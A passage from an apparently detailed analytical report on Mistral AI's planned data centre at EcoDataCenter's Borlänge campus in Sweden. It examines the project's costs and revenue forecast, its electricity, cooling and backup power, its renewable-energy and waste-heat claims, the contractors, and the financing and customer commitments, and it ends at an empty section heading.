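Both parts of the French calculation make that site look cheaper than it is. If the 13,800 chips use about 29 MW, the loan is €25 million per megawatt, and the gap between the two sites shrinks from threefold to twofold. The loan also may not cover the full cost of the chips. Linklaters describes it as limited recourse financing, which means the lenders depend mainly on the project for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. Banks that lend on such terms usually expect the borrower to put in some of its own money.

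Accounts also differ on what the loan pays for. Laurent reports that it is for buying the GPUs, while Linklaters lists "installation, operation and maintenance" of the hardware. Neither mentions the building, which falls under a separate arrangement with Eclairion. The €1.2 billion for Sweden could therefore cover much more than the loan does.

**Rent and electricity.** The February release calls the project a "long-term investment", so the total may include several years of payments to EcoDataCenter. The companies haven't published the rent or the price of power, so the estimates here use assumed rates. At €150 per kilowatt per month, rent on 23 MW would come to about €207 million over five years. Electricity at €50 per megawatt-hour would add about €60 million if the site drew 27 MW around the clock. Together they would come to roughly €270 million, a little under a quarter of the announced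 sum.

This would leave €930 million for the computers, or €40 million per megawatt, which is still well above the French figure. A ten-year contract would bring the cost per megawatt down to €29 million, close to the corrected figure for France. But Mistral would probably need to replace the GPUs within that time, so it would be odd to describe the project with a total that covered a decade of rent and only one set of chips.

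The €1.2 billion could also include EcoDataCenter's construction costs. If it does, it shouldn't include all of Mistral's rent as well, because EcoDataCenter recovers those costs through the rent. Bravida's electrical work in the first two halls, at SEK 200 million (roughly €18 million), would in any case be only a small part of the total.

The French loan works out at about €52,000 per GB300. Subtracting five years of rent and electricity at the assumed rates from the Swedish total leaves about €141,000 for each of 6,600 GPUs, or 2.7 times as much. That amount includes each GPU's share of storage and networking.

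Nvidia could plausibly charge much more for a chip that does 2.3 to 3.3 times as many calculations. But if the price rose as much as performance, customers would have little reason to upgrade except to save power and space. Higher chip prices probably explain a large part of the difference, but not all of it.

Press reports differ on whether the €1.2 billion is for the 23 MW data centre alone. The Financial Times described a €1.2 billion facility with 23 MW, while Tech.eu wrote that the data centre was "part of" a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden, which could include other spending. At €25 million per megawatt, €1.2 billion would pay for 48 MW, about twice what Mensch announced. The third hall, due in early 2028, could house the extra capacity, but no source names Mistral as its tenant.

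Mistral's wider budget gives this explanation some support. If its €4 billion plan is meant to pay for all of the 200 MW it wants across Europe by the end of 2027, the average is €20 million per megawatt. If €1.2 billion of that went to only 23 MW at Borlänge, Mistral would have €2.8 billion for the other 177 MW, or about €16 million per megawatt. It would be strange for one ordinary-sized site to cost about three times as much per megawatt as the rest. But the Financial Times, which reports both the €4 billion and the 200 MW, doesn't connect them, and Mistral could meet part of the 200 MW by renting computers that someone else has paid for.

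The €1.2 billion price can fit a 23 MW site if it includes at least five years of running costs and if Vera Rubin costs two to three times as much per chip as the GB300. It doesn't fit if the whole sum is for GPUs at close to the French price. The simplest explanation is that the total includes both running costs and more expensive chips. A later phase is also possible, but none has been announced.

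### Can the site earn €2 billion?

Mensch expects the Swedish data centre to bring in more than €2 billion of revenue over five years, the Financial Times reported. He said this created strong interest in financing it.

That would average €400 million a year, so this one 23 MW site would have to bring in more each year than the whole company's annualised revenue in early 2026, which was about €340 million.

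To meet the forecast, each of the 6,600 GPUs would have to earn about €7 for every hour of the year. The hourly rate would have to be higher in practice, because paying customers won't use every chip all the time. According to The Decoder, Mistral runs customers' work during the day and trains its own models on the same chips at night. If customers paid for only half of the hours, each paid hour would have to bring in about €14.

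It is also unclear when the five years start. The Financial Times wrote of "the next five years" in March 2026. If Mensch was counting from then and the site opens in mid-2027, it would have less than four years to earn the €2 billion. He may well have meant the first five years of operation, which would be a more natural way to judge an investment in an unfinished building.

The revenue target is easier to reach if Mensch counted more than GPU rental. Mistral sells its models and custom software along with computing, and the forecast may include all of that revenue. If so, it is a less useful guide to whether the hardware pays for itself, because the models and software have costs of their own.

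How much of the revenue would be left over depends on what the €1.2 billion covers, which is still unknown. If it includes five years of rent and power, Mistral would have €800 million for staff, interest and model development. If it covers only equipment, those costs would take about €270 million of the €800 million. Either way, the project makes sense on Mensch's numbers, but it would not if revenue were around half of the forecast.

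Mistral has since found a way to reduce that risk. In *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, Stanciuc (2026) described how companies commit money now for computing that Mistral will provide later. The commitments last about five years and can't be ended early. Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* reported a further commitment from Microsoft in July. Together, these commitments make a five-year forecast more credible than it was in March, but Mistral hasn't disclosed how much of this money it expects to earn at Borlänge.

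### How far does 23 MW go towards Mistral's targets?

Bruyères-le-Châtel and Borlänge total 67 MW, a third of the 200 MW that Mistral wants by the end of 2027. The 40 MW cluster with Scaleway would raise the total to 107 MW, if Mistral counts it. Mistral would still need another 93 MW to reach its target, about four times its share of Borlänge.

This is a lot to build in the time available, since the Borlänge halls will take almost two years from the start of construction to mid-2027. But Linklaters and the Financial Times both wrote that Mistral aims to "secure" 200 MW, so a signed contract for capacity that opens later might count towards the target.

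In August 2026 Mistral set a further target of up to 1 GW across Europe by 2030. Stanciuc noted that almost none of it existed yet. Borlänge would supply 2.3 per cent of the 1 GW. Going from 200 MW to 1 GW would mean adding 800 MW in about three years, roughly 35 times Mistral's share of the Borlänge site.

Some of that growth could happen at Borlänge. The campus has access to about ten times the power Mistral needs at first, and EcoDataCenter still advertises up to 600 MW there. Mistral would have to compete with other tenants for that power unless its contract includes an option to expand, which the companies haven't announced.

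Sites in the United States are much larger. Tom's Hardware reports a capacity of 1.2 GW for the Stargate facility in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. That figure covers the whole project, some of which may not yet be running in late 2026. Once complete, the facility will have about 52 times the capacity of Mistral's share of Borlänge, and more than Mistral hopes to have in all of Europe by 2030.

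## How will it be powered and cooled?

Mistral's computers in Borlänge will run on electricity from the public grid, with backup generators on site. Rooftop coolers will probably remove most of their heat. EcoDataCenter also advertises renewable power, cooling from the Dalälven river and a link to the town's heating plants, but it has published little about how these will work at Borlänge.

### The grid connection

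Baxtel reports that the high-voltage supply at Kvarnsveden starts at a station owned by Ellevio, a Swedish grid company. It will feed the two substations that Borlänge Energi is building next to the halls to reduce the voltage from 145 to 10 kilovolts. Smaller transformers will then lower it to a level the equipment can use. The local network belongs to AB Borlänge Energi Elnät, the municipal utility's grid company.

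Baxtel gives no source for these details, but they fit the permit documents. Briab describes a switchyard just east of the site and six planned receiving stations for the full campus. The first two, presumably the ones Borlänge Energi is building now, would hold about 16 tonnes of transformer oil each. The four later stations would hold about 35 tonnes each, so they will probably be much larger.

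Borlänge is in SE3, the bidding zone that also includes Stockholm. Much of Sweden's hydropower comes from the two zones further north, and the transmission lines between the zones have limited capacity. The campus will therefore pay the SE3 price, even when electricity is cheaper in the north.

EcoDataCenter hasn't published its grid agreement, so it is unclear whether the 250 MW it expects at launch is guaranteed at all hours or whether the grid companies can ask it to use less when the network is strained. At its Falun site, EcoDataCenter secured 80 MW through a joint project with Ellevio and the local utility, Falu Energi & Vatten, which strengthened the grid between Borlänge and Falun. EcoDataCenter financed the work, investing about SEK 50 million. It may have a similar arrangement at Borlänge, but it hasn't disclosed who is paying for the new substations.

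### How much electricity will it use?

If Mistral's 23 MW is IT load and the computers run at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, they will use about 201 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The table also shows the larger figures for the campus.

| Load | What it covers | Annual use at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 23 MW | Mistral's computers | 201 GWh |
| 26–30 MW | The same with cooling, at Falun's designed PUE of 1.15 to 1.3 | 232–262 GWh |
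| 250 MW | All the power available to the campus at launch | 2,190 GWh |
| 600 MW | The campus at its largest advertised size | 5,256 GWh |

Mistral's computers would need about as much electricity as 10,000 Swedish houses with electric heating, assuming each house uses very roughly 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is a lot for one tenant in a medium-sized town, but only about 0.15 per cent of the roughly 135,000 GWh Sweden uses in a year. The campus would account for 1.6 per cent at 250 MW and nearly 4 per cent at 600 MW.

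These figures are all upper limits, because computers rarely draw their full rated power all year and the halls due in 2027 need only about a tenth of the 250 MW. If EcoDataCenter fills the campus over eight to ten years, as Baxtel expects, the grid companies will have some time to prepare.

They will have to prepare for other projects too. Capacity's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter launch Sweden AI data centre project* (2026) reported that Nordic power demand, apparently from data centres, could quadruple by 2032.

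Rural areas can have surplus electricity, and data centres may help balance the grid by using it, according to a Guardian report on the Falun site cited in EconoTimes' *Sweden's Falun Data Center Reuses Computing Heat for District Heating*. This is only partly convincing, because a data centre that runs at a constant load also keeps drawing power during a shortage. It helps balance the grid only if it can cut its use on request, for example by pausing model training. Neither Mistral nor EcoDataCenter has announced such an arrangement for Borlänge.

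### What happens in a power cut?

In most data centres, batteries supply power from the moment the grid fails until the generators start. At Borlänge the generators will run mainly on HVO, a diesel substitute made from vegetable oils and waste fats, though Briab's study also allows for ordinary diesel.

EcoDataCenter should rarely need backup power. The last outage on the regional grid was in 2018 and lasted 29 minutes, according to AFRY's *Bullerutredning EcoDC Borlänge* (2026), a noise study that cites Borlänge Energi.

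The region's outages over the past ten years add up to less than three hours, and the planned fuel reserves are far larger than that record would require. The full campus would store 8,000 cubic metres of fuel, which contain about 76 GWh of energy, assuming 9.5 kilowatt-hours per litre. Even with every generator at maximum output, burning fuel at a rate of 2,700 MW, the tanks would last about 28 hours.

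AFRY assigns eight generators to each of the buildings labelled B1 and B2, presumably the first two to open. If these generators are of average size for the campus, eight would produce about 23 MW. A building with 12 MW of computers would need 14 to 16 MW including cooling, so two generators could fail and the rest could still carry the full load. The number and type of generators are preliminary.

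The generators will affect the neighbours mostly when EcoDataCenter tests them. The company plans to run each one for about an hour a month, ten months a year, with 8 to 11 running at the same time. Once or twice a year, it also plans to run all the generators at one building together for two to three hours. All tests will take place during the day on weekdays, and AFRY calculates that they will stay within the daytime noise guideline. If a power cut started every generator on the full campus, the noise would exceed the guidelines at several homes.

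Officials have commented more on the exhaust than on the noise. Borlänge kommun expects the site to meet air-quality standards and wants EcoDataCenter to plan its monthly tests well ahead. SMHI, the weather agency, pointed out in its response to the first permit application, *Yttrande över Kungörelse* (2025), that the company's air study used measurements from 2019. In the most polluted hours of 2023, the level was about 65 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 45 in the study. SMHI asked EcoDataCenter to make the age of the data clear, but didn't object to the project.

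A similar dispute in Falun went further. The municipality's building and environment board wanted the permit to ban full-scale tests during temperature inversions, when a layer of warm air traps exhaust near the ground. According to SMHI's *Yttrande över underrättelse*, EcoDataCenter replied that it is hard to tell when an inversion is under way and that full-scale tests need careful advance planning. The company has to book staff and warn customers, but weather forecasts would usually let it postpone a test it runs only once or twice a year.

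### Is the electricity 100 per cent renewable?

EcoDataCenter advertises "100%" renewable electricity "on-site" at Borlänge, from local hydropower and wind. Neither company has announced a contract for that electricity. The term "on-site" is misleading because the hydropower station next to the campus belongs to Fortum, and Briab writes that the data centre will take its power from the grid.

Data centre operators usually support such claims with two instruments. The first is a power purchase agreement (PPA), in which the buyer and a named producer agree on a price and a volume for several years. The producer feeds electricity into the grid, and the buyer draws electricity from it elsewhere. Power from all producers mixes in the grid and flows according to the network's layout and load, regardless of the contract.

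The second instrument is the guarantee of origin, an electronic certificate that a producer receives for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The producer can sell it with the electricity or separately. To claim the electricity as its own, a company has the certificate cancelled so that nobody else can use it. Mistral would need about 201,000 certificates a year for its computers, or up to 262,000 with cooling.

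Buyers can generally match certificates with their consumption over a whole year. A data centre could therefore use power from any source on a windless winter night, cover it with certificates from a windy week in spring and claim 100 per cent renewable electricity. The claim would be correct under the rules even if the power used that night wasn't renewable.

Conversely, Fortum's Kvarnsveden station is so close to the campus that some of its electricity may well reach the data halls, even if EcoDataCenter never buys certificates from it.

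### What the Fortum agreement covers

EcoDataCenter has a hydropower contract with Fortum, but it is for the Falun data centre, where the American cloud company CoreWeave is installing AI computers. Fortum (2026) announced on 22 June that it would supply 10 MW, with guarantees of origin, from its nearby power stations on the Dalälven. The contract runs for five years, from January 2026 to the end of 2030, although Baxtel calls it a four-year deal.

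The Fortum deal is for 10 MW around the clock, or about 88 GWh a year, which is an eighth of what Falun would use at its full 80 MW. Water Power Magazine's *Fortum to supply hydropower to EcoDataCenter in Sweden* describes the deal as covering part of EcoDataCenter's demand. The same amount would cover 44 per cent of the electricity for Mistral's computers at Borlänge, or 4 per cent of what the campus would use at 250 MW.

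Fortum also takes on "balance responsibility" for Falun, which means it must plan for the site's consumption and settle any difference between the plan and actual use. Hydropower suits a data centre well in this respect because, unlike wind, water can often be held in a reservoir and released when demand rises.

The deal probably didn't add any renewable generation. Fortum owns, co-owns or operates 39 hydropower stations along the Dalälven, and neither company linked the contract to a new station. Fortum illustrated its Swedish announcement with a picture of Bullerforsen, where it has a station about 1.3 km south of the Borlänge campus. If the contract includes that station, some of the hydropower closest to Mistral's computers is already assigned, on paper, to CoreWeave's computers in Falun.

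EcoDataCenter has also made a weaker claim about its electricity. An annual report from one of its companies, EcoDC Stockholm AB, says EcoDataCenter "primarily" uses renewable electricity such as hydropower or wind. The report may well be older than the plans for Borlänge, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

The 100 per cent claim is plausible, since certificates for Nordic hydropower are easy to buy in the volume the first halls need, but for now it is a statement of intent. EcoDataCenter could support it by publishing a contract or a record of cancelled certificates once the site opens.

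Renewable power also has environmental drawbacks, which the company's promise of "minimal environmental impact" does not address. Sweco's *Dagvattenutredning inför ansökan om tillstånd enligt miljöbalken* (2026), a drainage study for the permit application, notes that the 14 km stretch of river past the site has four dams. Authorities rate the stretch's ecological status as unsatisfactory because hydropower alters the flow and stops fish from moving freely. They have set no target for improving it because the necessary measures would reduce electricity production that they consider important to society.

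### From the chip to the outside air

Air carries heat poorly, so racks as powerful as Vera Rubin use liquid. In a typical system of this kind, the heat leaves in four steps:

1. A metal plate with narrow channels sits on top of each chip. Liquid flows through the channels and absorbs the heat.
2. The warm liquid flows out of the rack to a heat exchanger, where thin metal walls separate it from a second loop of liquid. Heat passes through the walls, but the liquids don't mix.
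3. Pumps move the second loop to coolers outside the building.
4. Fans blow outside air over the coolers' pipes. The liquid gives up its heat to the air and returns to collect more.

In the permit documents, Briab expects each building to hold perhaps 80 to 320 cubic metres of cooling fluid, and AFRY's calculations include 24 coolers on the roof of B1 and another 24 on B2. The fluid would contain 25 to 50 per cent ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, because the cooling loop is exposed to Dalarna's winters. If each building has 12 MW of computers, each cooler would have to remove about 500 kilowatts of heat. That is within the normal range for industrial units, so the roof coolers alone could handle all the heat from Mistral's computers.

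AFRY assumes many more coolers on other buildings, with 48 on each of eight later buildings and 96 on each of the last two. This supports the idea that the first halls are the smallest on the campus. The third building, B3, has a different design, with 16 coolers on the ground and 80 condensing units, which are parts of a refrigeration system.

### Why warm water helps

Coolers of this kind work only while the outside air is colder than the liquid. If the computers need water at 20°C, the coolers can't supply it on a 25°C summer day. The operator then has to use chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use a lot of electricity to run their compressors.

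Nvidia designed Vera Rubin to accept much warmer water, up to 45°C. On a 30°C day, a cooler that brings the water to within ten degrees of the air temperature would deliver it at 40°C, cold enough for the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that Rubin chips need no traditional water chillers, Capacity reported. Borlänge rarely gets hotter than 30°C, so the data centre should be able to run without them for nearly the whole year.

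EcoDataCenter nevertheless plans to install chillers, which will contain the roughly 30 tonnes of ammonia listed in the permit application. It may also use about 3 tonnes of another refrigerant, R1234ze. The company hasn't explained how it will use the chillers, but a colocation operator has good reasons to install them. Other tenants may bring computers that need colder water, and equipment such as batteries and transformers heats the air in the room. Mistral's racks may need the chillers very little.

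Ammonia is an efficient refrigerant but toxic, and there are homes and a school nearby. Borlänge kommun summarises a study that rates the risk as low for three possible accidents, provided that EcoDataCenter maintains the machines and has working gas alarms and emergency routines. A small leak from a faulty part is fairly likely at some point in the site's lifetime. A release through a safety valve could produce harmful concentrations, though not at the school or the nearest homes. A complete pipe break with several safety barriers failing at once is unlikely. The study also suggests pointing the safety valves more directly upwards, so that escaping gas spreads over a smaller area.

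The coolers' main drawback is their fan noise, which would push the full campus over the night-time guideline at two nearby homes. AFRY found that the data centre and Borlänge Energi's heating plant would together exceed the guideline at a third home, on Glans väg, where the heating plant is the louder of the two. EcoDataCenter has promised that the final design will meet the guideline. Liquid cooling with warm water could help, because fans can turn more slowly when the liquid is much hotter than the air.

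### Will the river cool it?

EcoDataCenter lists "cooling from the Dalaälven River" among the advantages of the Borlänge site. In a river-cooled data centre, pumps draw river water through a filter to a heat exchanger, where it absorbs heat from the building's cooling loop. The water then returns to the river a few degrees warmer.

To remove 23 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C, EcoDataCenter would have to pump about 550 litres a second. If the river carried 200 cubic metres a second, the heat from Mistral's computers would warm it by only about 0.03°C once the water had mixed. The heat from a 600 MW campus would warm it by about 0.7°C, and by more near the outlet or when the flow was low.

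In its *Yttrande över Avgränsningssamråd enligt miljöbalken* (2024), SMHI asked for more information on the planned water intake and discharge point, including whether all the water would return to the Dalälven. It also suggested that EcoDataCenter consider calculating how the heat would spread. By March 2025, SMHI was satisfied that the company had taken its comments into account, and it had no new comments about the river. It didn't describe what EcoDataCenter had changed or added.

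The company may have reduced or dropped its plans for river water. The 2026 studies assume that coolers will remove the heat, and AFRY assumes that the coolers at all 13 buildings run at full capacity. The municipality also recorded, when it screened the 1.2-hectare strip beside the main road, that the plan would not affect "water operations", a legal category that includes taking water from a river. This is weaker evidence because the strip is a small part of the site.

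Neither company has published a limit on how much river water the campus may use or how warm the water may be when it is returned. The court's notice of the first application mentions only the generators and the associated data centre. On the available evidence, Mistral's first halls will be cooled by air, and river cooling is at most an option for later.

The roof coolers may use some water. Sweco writes that they could have an adiabatic function, which moistens the incoming air on hot days. The water evaporates and cools the air, so the coolers can bring the cooling liquid to a lower temperature. Water that doesn't evaporate runs off into the drains. Based on experience in Falun, Sweco estimates this runoff at 500 to 3,400 cubic metres per building a year, or at most 1.4 litres a second on average for all 13 buildings. Total consumption would be higher, because the estimate excludes the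 water that evaporates.

The source of that water could become an issue, as it did in Falun. In *Beslut om slutliga villkor för EcoDataCenter i Dalarna AB*, the county administration, Länsstyrelsen Dalarna, ordered EcoDataCenter to stop cooling with municipal drinking water there and switch to another source as soon as it had the necessary permits. The Borlänge site is also within the municipal water network's area, and EcoDataCenter hasn't announced where the water for its coolers would come from. Mistral's halls should need little of it, because Rubin can be cooled with warm water.

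### What Falun's PUE can show

EcoDataCenter has published no power usage effectiveness (PUE) figure for Borlänge. The best substitute is the Nordic Investment Bank's range of 1.15 to 1.3 for new buildings at Falun. In that range, cooling and other overheads for Mistral's 23 MW would use 30 to 60 GWh a year.

Falun is a good comparison in that it has the same operator and nearly the same climate, which is especially important when outside air does most of the cooling. But the bank's figures are design values, and a building's measured PUE can be worse, particularly in the first months, when pumps and transformers serve a half-empty hall. The range also covers buildings for several kinds of customer. A hall full of liquid-cooled racks that rarely needs chillers should have a PUE near the lower end of the range, or even below it.

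PUE also doesn't count water use or give credit for heat that warms other buildings. It can even get worse when a site uses less electricity. Liquid cooling, for example, removes most of the small fans inside the computers, whose power counts as IT load. This reduces both the site's total consumption and the IT load that PUE divides it by, so the ratio can rise.

### Where will the waste heat go?

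Reusing heat from Mistral's computers would be worthwhile, because 23 MW of constant heat adds up to about 200 GWh a year. Falun already has a working system for this. EconoTimes, citing The Guardian, wrote in November 2026 that much of the surplus heat there dries wood pellets and some goes into the town's district heating network, which pipes hot water from central plants to buildings. The municipality started the project in 2010, according to John Wernvik, EcoDataCenter's head of external relations and sustainability.

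The same article gives Falun's capacity as 80 MW and its electricity mix as 75 per cent hydropower and 25 per cent wind. It doesn't give the amount of heat the site recovers, so readers can't tell whether Falun reuses most of its heat or only a small share.

Drying is a good use for a data centre's heat because it works at fairly low temperatures and is needed all year, whereas homes need little heating in summer. Pellets dried in summer can also be burned in winter, which stores some of the benefit. EcoDataCenter's *Data Center* describes this as converting surplus energy into fuel, which slightly overstates the role of the heat, since most of the energy in a pellet comes from the wood and the heat only removes water. Burning pellets also releases carbon dioxide, though The Guardian considered this arguably carbon-neutral within the timber industry's cycle.

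At Borlänge, EcoDataCenter promises "integration with Borlänge Energi heating plants". It has not announced a contract, a volume of heat or a starting date, and it has not mentioned pellets there. The company has shown at Falun that it can run such a system, but it is not clear whether Mistral's halls will have one when they open.

The location is favourable for reusing the data centre's heat, because the old mill site already has district heating pipes and a Borlänge Energi heating plant next door. Trucks deliver fuel to the plant, with up to two truck movements an hour at night. An earlier noise study proposed halving that number, among other measures, to reduce noise at the homes on Glans väg. Heat from the data centre could reduce the plant's need for fuel, and so the number of deliveries.

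Temperature is the main technical obstacle to using the waste heat for district heating. Liquid leaving the racks might be at 50 to 60°C, while Swedish district heating networks commonly send out water at 70°C or more, especially in winter. Heat pumps can make up the difference, but they cost money and use electricity. Vera Rubin's tolerance of warm water also helps, because a heat pump uses less electricity when it starts from a higher temperature.

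Demand could be a harder problem. The town needs most of its heat in winter, while Mistral's computers will produce about the same amount every month. Even if Borlänge Energi takes a large share in January, the roof coolers will need enough capacity to remove all of the heat in summer. EcoDataCenter can therefore open the first halls without the heating link and add it later.

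## Who is building, supplying and using it?

EcoDataCenter owns the site and hires the builders, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Mistral will install the computers and run them for itself and its customers. In the summer of 2026, Mistral agreed to provide future computing capacity in Europe to Microsoft and to a group of European companies. Neither deal specifies Borlänge as the source of that capacity.

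### EcoDataCenter's record

EcoDataCenter started in Falun in 2015 as a joint venture between the local energy company, Falu Energi & Vatten, and a data centre operator, EcoDC AB. The Nordic property company Areim bought a majority stake in 2018 for around SEK 200 million, according to the article that BeBeez reposted. A year later, Areim merged the business with another Swedish operator, Fortlax.

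In April 2025 EcoDataCenter sold three of its data centres, two in Stockholm and one in Piteå, to the investor CapMan Infra. The sale was part of a move into "hyperscale" data centres, which are very large sites for a few big customers. EcoDataCenter broke ground at Borlänge five months later.

EcoDataCenter's customers at Falun include CoreWeave and DeepL, a German translation company. It also lists BMW as a customer. DeepL uses a DGX SuperPod in Falun, Nvidia's standard design for linking many racks, with GB200 chips. This is probably the best evidence that EcoDataCenter can house Mistral's equipment, because GB200 racks also need liquid cooling and far more power than ordinary servers. Mistral's Vera Rubin racks draw even more power, so EcoDataCenter can't simply repeat what it did for DeepL.

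EcoDataCenter is also planning a third campus, in Smedjebacken, another municipality in Dalarna. It has agreed to buy 52 hectares there, with 150 MW available immediately, and expects 125 to 150 permanent jobs once the campus is complete. Construction will start when the permits are ready, which the company expects in early 2027. The first Borlänge halls should be in their last months of work then, so the two sites may compete for local electricians and pipe fitters. This competition is more likely to affect the later Borlänge halls than Mistral's.

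### Who owns and finances the operator?

The Areim DC Fund, which invests in Nordic data centres, has owned all of EcoDataCenter since 2023, according to Areim, which runs the fund. The money comes from institutional investors, which Areim describes as Nordic and international but doesn't name in its funding announcements.

EcoDataCenter had raised a lot of money before it announced Mistral as a tenant. In 2025 the fund raised another €450 million, bringing its total to €900 million. Then in September, the month construction began in Borlänge, EcoDataCenter borrowed SEK 6.7 billion (about €600 million) from Deutsche Bank to expand across the Nordic market. Areim put the total raised over three years, including debt, at SEK 20 billion (about €1.8 billion).

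Data Centre Solutions' *EcoDataCenter accelerates growth journey with EUR 450 million in new funding* reported that Areim and EcoDataCenter had secured about €1.2 billion over two years. Areim had raised this money before the Mistral deal, and the total matches the investment announced with Mistral only by coincidence.

EcoDataCenter therefore probably didn't need Mistral's money to build the first halls, which is consistent with Mistral leasing them. But Areim didn't say how much of the Deutsche Bank loan is for Borlänge, and a signed tenant makes it easier to borrow for the later halls.

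### Who is putting up the halls?

Two Swedish contractors have announced work at Kvarnsveden. ByggPartner, a construction company from Dalarna with about 600 employees, is building the first hall, and Bravida is fitting out three halls.

| Contractor | Announced | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByggPartner | December 2025 | Installations and extra groundwork for the first hall, added to an order from October | About SEK 180 million |
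| Bravida | April 2026 | Electricity supply, power and lighting in two halls | About SEK 200 million |
| Bravida | July 2026 | Electricity supply, power, lighting and cooling in another hall | SEK 650 million |

ByggPartner's parent company, ByggPartnerGruppen, announced the December order in *Ny order till ByggPartner befäster företagets roll i EcoDataCenters expansion* (2025). Trains would start delivering the frame that month, and construction of the hall would begin after the New Year. The September 2025 ceremony therefore marked the start of work on the site, about three months before the first hall began to go up.

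The halls will have timber frames, like those in Falun. ByggPartnerGruppen's *Nytt prestigefullt samverkansuppdrag til ByggPartner* (2025) reports that ByggPartner had already built five halls in Falun, with a total area of about 35,000 square metres, and was starting a sixth. Using the same builder and a familiar design lowers the risk of delay.

Bravida has also worked for EcoDataCenter before. It says its projects include eight EcoDataCenter data centres in Borlänge and Falun, four of which are complete. Three of the other four are the halls at Kvarnsveden, so the remaining one is presumably under way in Falun.

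ByggPartner's December order may cover some of the cooling that Bravida's April contract leaves out, but the announcement doesn't specify which installations it includes.

**Contractors have announced contracts only with EcoDataCenter, and none of the announcements mentions Mistral or any other tenant.** If Baxtel is right that Mistral is taking 23 of the 24 MW in the first two buildings, ByggPartner's order and Bravida's April contract are in practice for Mistral's halls, and Bravida's July contract is for someone else's. Borlänge Energi is building substations for the whole campus.

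The contracts also give a rough idea of what the buildings cost. ByggPartner's contract for its sixth hall in Falun was worth about SEK 300 million. If each of the first two Borlänge halls costs the same, and both need the extra work in ByggPartner's December order, construction and Bravida's electrical work would total about SEK 1.2 billion, or €105 million. That is less than a tenth of the announced €1.2 billion. Generators and cooling machines would add to that total if EcoDataCenter buys them separately, but most of the investment must be for something other than the halls.

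Mistral hasn't announced who will build its racks. Nvidia designs the chips and the rack, but several companies assemble and sell the finished machines, so Mistral may have another supplier it hasn't named.

### Who will use the computers?

Mistral plans to use the same chips to serve customers by day and train models by night, The Decoder reported. About 60 per cent of Mistral's revenue comes from Europe, so demand should drop when European offices close. Training can use the spare chips because the software regularly saves the model's state, so a job can stop in the morning and resume from the last save in the evening.

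Training only at night probably suits smaller jobs best. A large model can take weeks of continuous computing, and a night-only schedule would more than double that time. Mistral may prefer to use part of the site for training around the clock and the rest for customers.

The plan also works better with customers that pay for each request, because the chips are free when those customers aren't using them. A company that rents a fixed number of GPUs normally has them day and night, so Mistral can't train its own models on them in the evening.

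Mistral hasn't named any customer for Borlänge. Uffindell (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn to scale sovereign AI infrastructure*, put Mistral's customers at more than 125 large companies worldwide, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Most customers run Mistral's models on computers they have arranged themselves, so only some will need space at a site like Borlänge. Demand is likely to grow, though. According to VentureBeat, Lacroix told the company's conference in May 2026 that computing was increasingly scarce and that Mistral was building data centres to secure it for customers as well as itself.

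### European Compute Units

In August 2026, Mistral introduced advance commitments called European Compute Units (ECUs). Buyers can use the capacity for any product on Mistral Compute. Mistral can show the commitments to lenders as evidence of future income and borrow against them to build more.

The terms, about five years with no early exit, come from an interview Lacroix gave to European Business Magazine, according to Stanciuc. The first five buyers are:

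- ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines
- Amadeus, a Spanish travel technology company
- Capgemini, a French consultancy
- Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution
- CMA CGM, a French shipping group

The buyers accept the risk that Mistral builds late in return for a claim on computing that may be hard to get later. It is difficult to judge whether that is a good bargain, because Mistral AI's announcement omits the price of a unit, the amount of computing it buys, and what buyers receive if a site opens late.

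The list of buyers is also weaker evidence of demand than it looks. ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025 and was Mistral's largest shareholder in May 2026. Stanciuc points out that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand in the open market. ASML gains if its Mistral shares rise in value, so it has a reason to sign beyond its own need for computing. Caisse des Dépôts isn't a fully independent customer either, because it part-owns Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, which has invested in Mistral and lent it money.

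**The units are not tied to Borlänge.** They give access to "Mistral-built infrastructure" in Europe, and the announcement names no site. Mistral wrote that the commitments would help determine what it builds and where, which suggests they are mainly meant to support new sites. But Borlänge is due to open in 2027, well before most of the capacity Mistral wants by 2030, so some buyers could easily end up using the Borlänge site.

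### Microsoft's agreement

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a "multibillion-dollar" deal. Microsoft is paying for computing, although some headlines described the deal as funding Mistral's expansion. Microsoft was already a shareholder, but its president, Brad Smith, said the deal included no new stake in Mistral, according to Dastin (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*.

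Microsoft and Mistral did not disclose the deal's exact value or the amount of computing it covers, according to *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision. Mistral told AFP that the deal "gives us greater visibility to speed up the financing and development" of Mistral Compute. Like the compute units, the deal gives Mistral a commitment it can show to banks. Microsoft's commitment is probably worth more to a lender because few companies are more creditworthy.

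Microsoft is also helping Mistral with sales. It is adding Mistral's models to its tools for building AI applications, and the two companies plan to approach some customers together. Two-thirds of Mistral's customers already work with Microsoft, according to *Microsoft i miljardavtal med europeisk AI-utmanare* (Colliander, 2026).

It is less clear where the computing will come from:

- Dastin, reporting for Reuters after a joint interview with Smith and Mensch, wrote that Azure customers would use Mistral's data centres in France.
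- Baxtel has Microsoft renting capacity in France and Sweden, but gives no source.
- Colliander mentioned the Swedish investment as a local connection, without reporting that Microsoft would use it.
- The companies' joint release, which AAP carried, names no site.

According to the release, Mistral's new capacity will include "thousands of the latest NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs". This points towards Borlänge, the only site for which Mistral has publicly named that chip. But Mistral could also install it in France, where it is adding other sites.

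The deal is also probably too large for Borlänge to be the only site involved. "Multibillion" implies at least $2 billion, or about €1.8 billion, and Mensch expects Borlänge to bring in a little over €2 billion in five years. If Microsoft's agreement runs for a similar period, it would take up nearly the whole site, leaving little capacity for other customers or Mistral's own models.

**The companies have published nothing that links the Microsoft agreement to Borlänge.** Dastin's report is the best evidence of where the computing will be, and it points to France. Baxtel may have added Sweden only because Mistral is building there. Microsoft could still use Borlänge later if the contract lets Mistral choose where to provide the capacity.

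### Is it a "fully European AI stack"?

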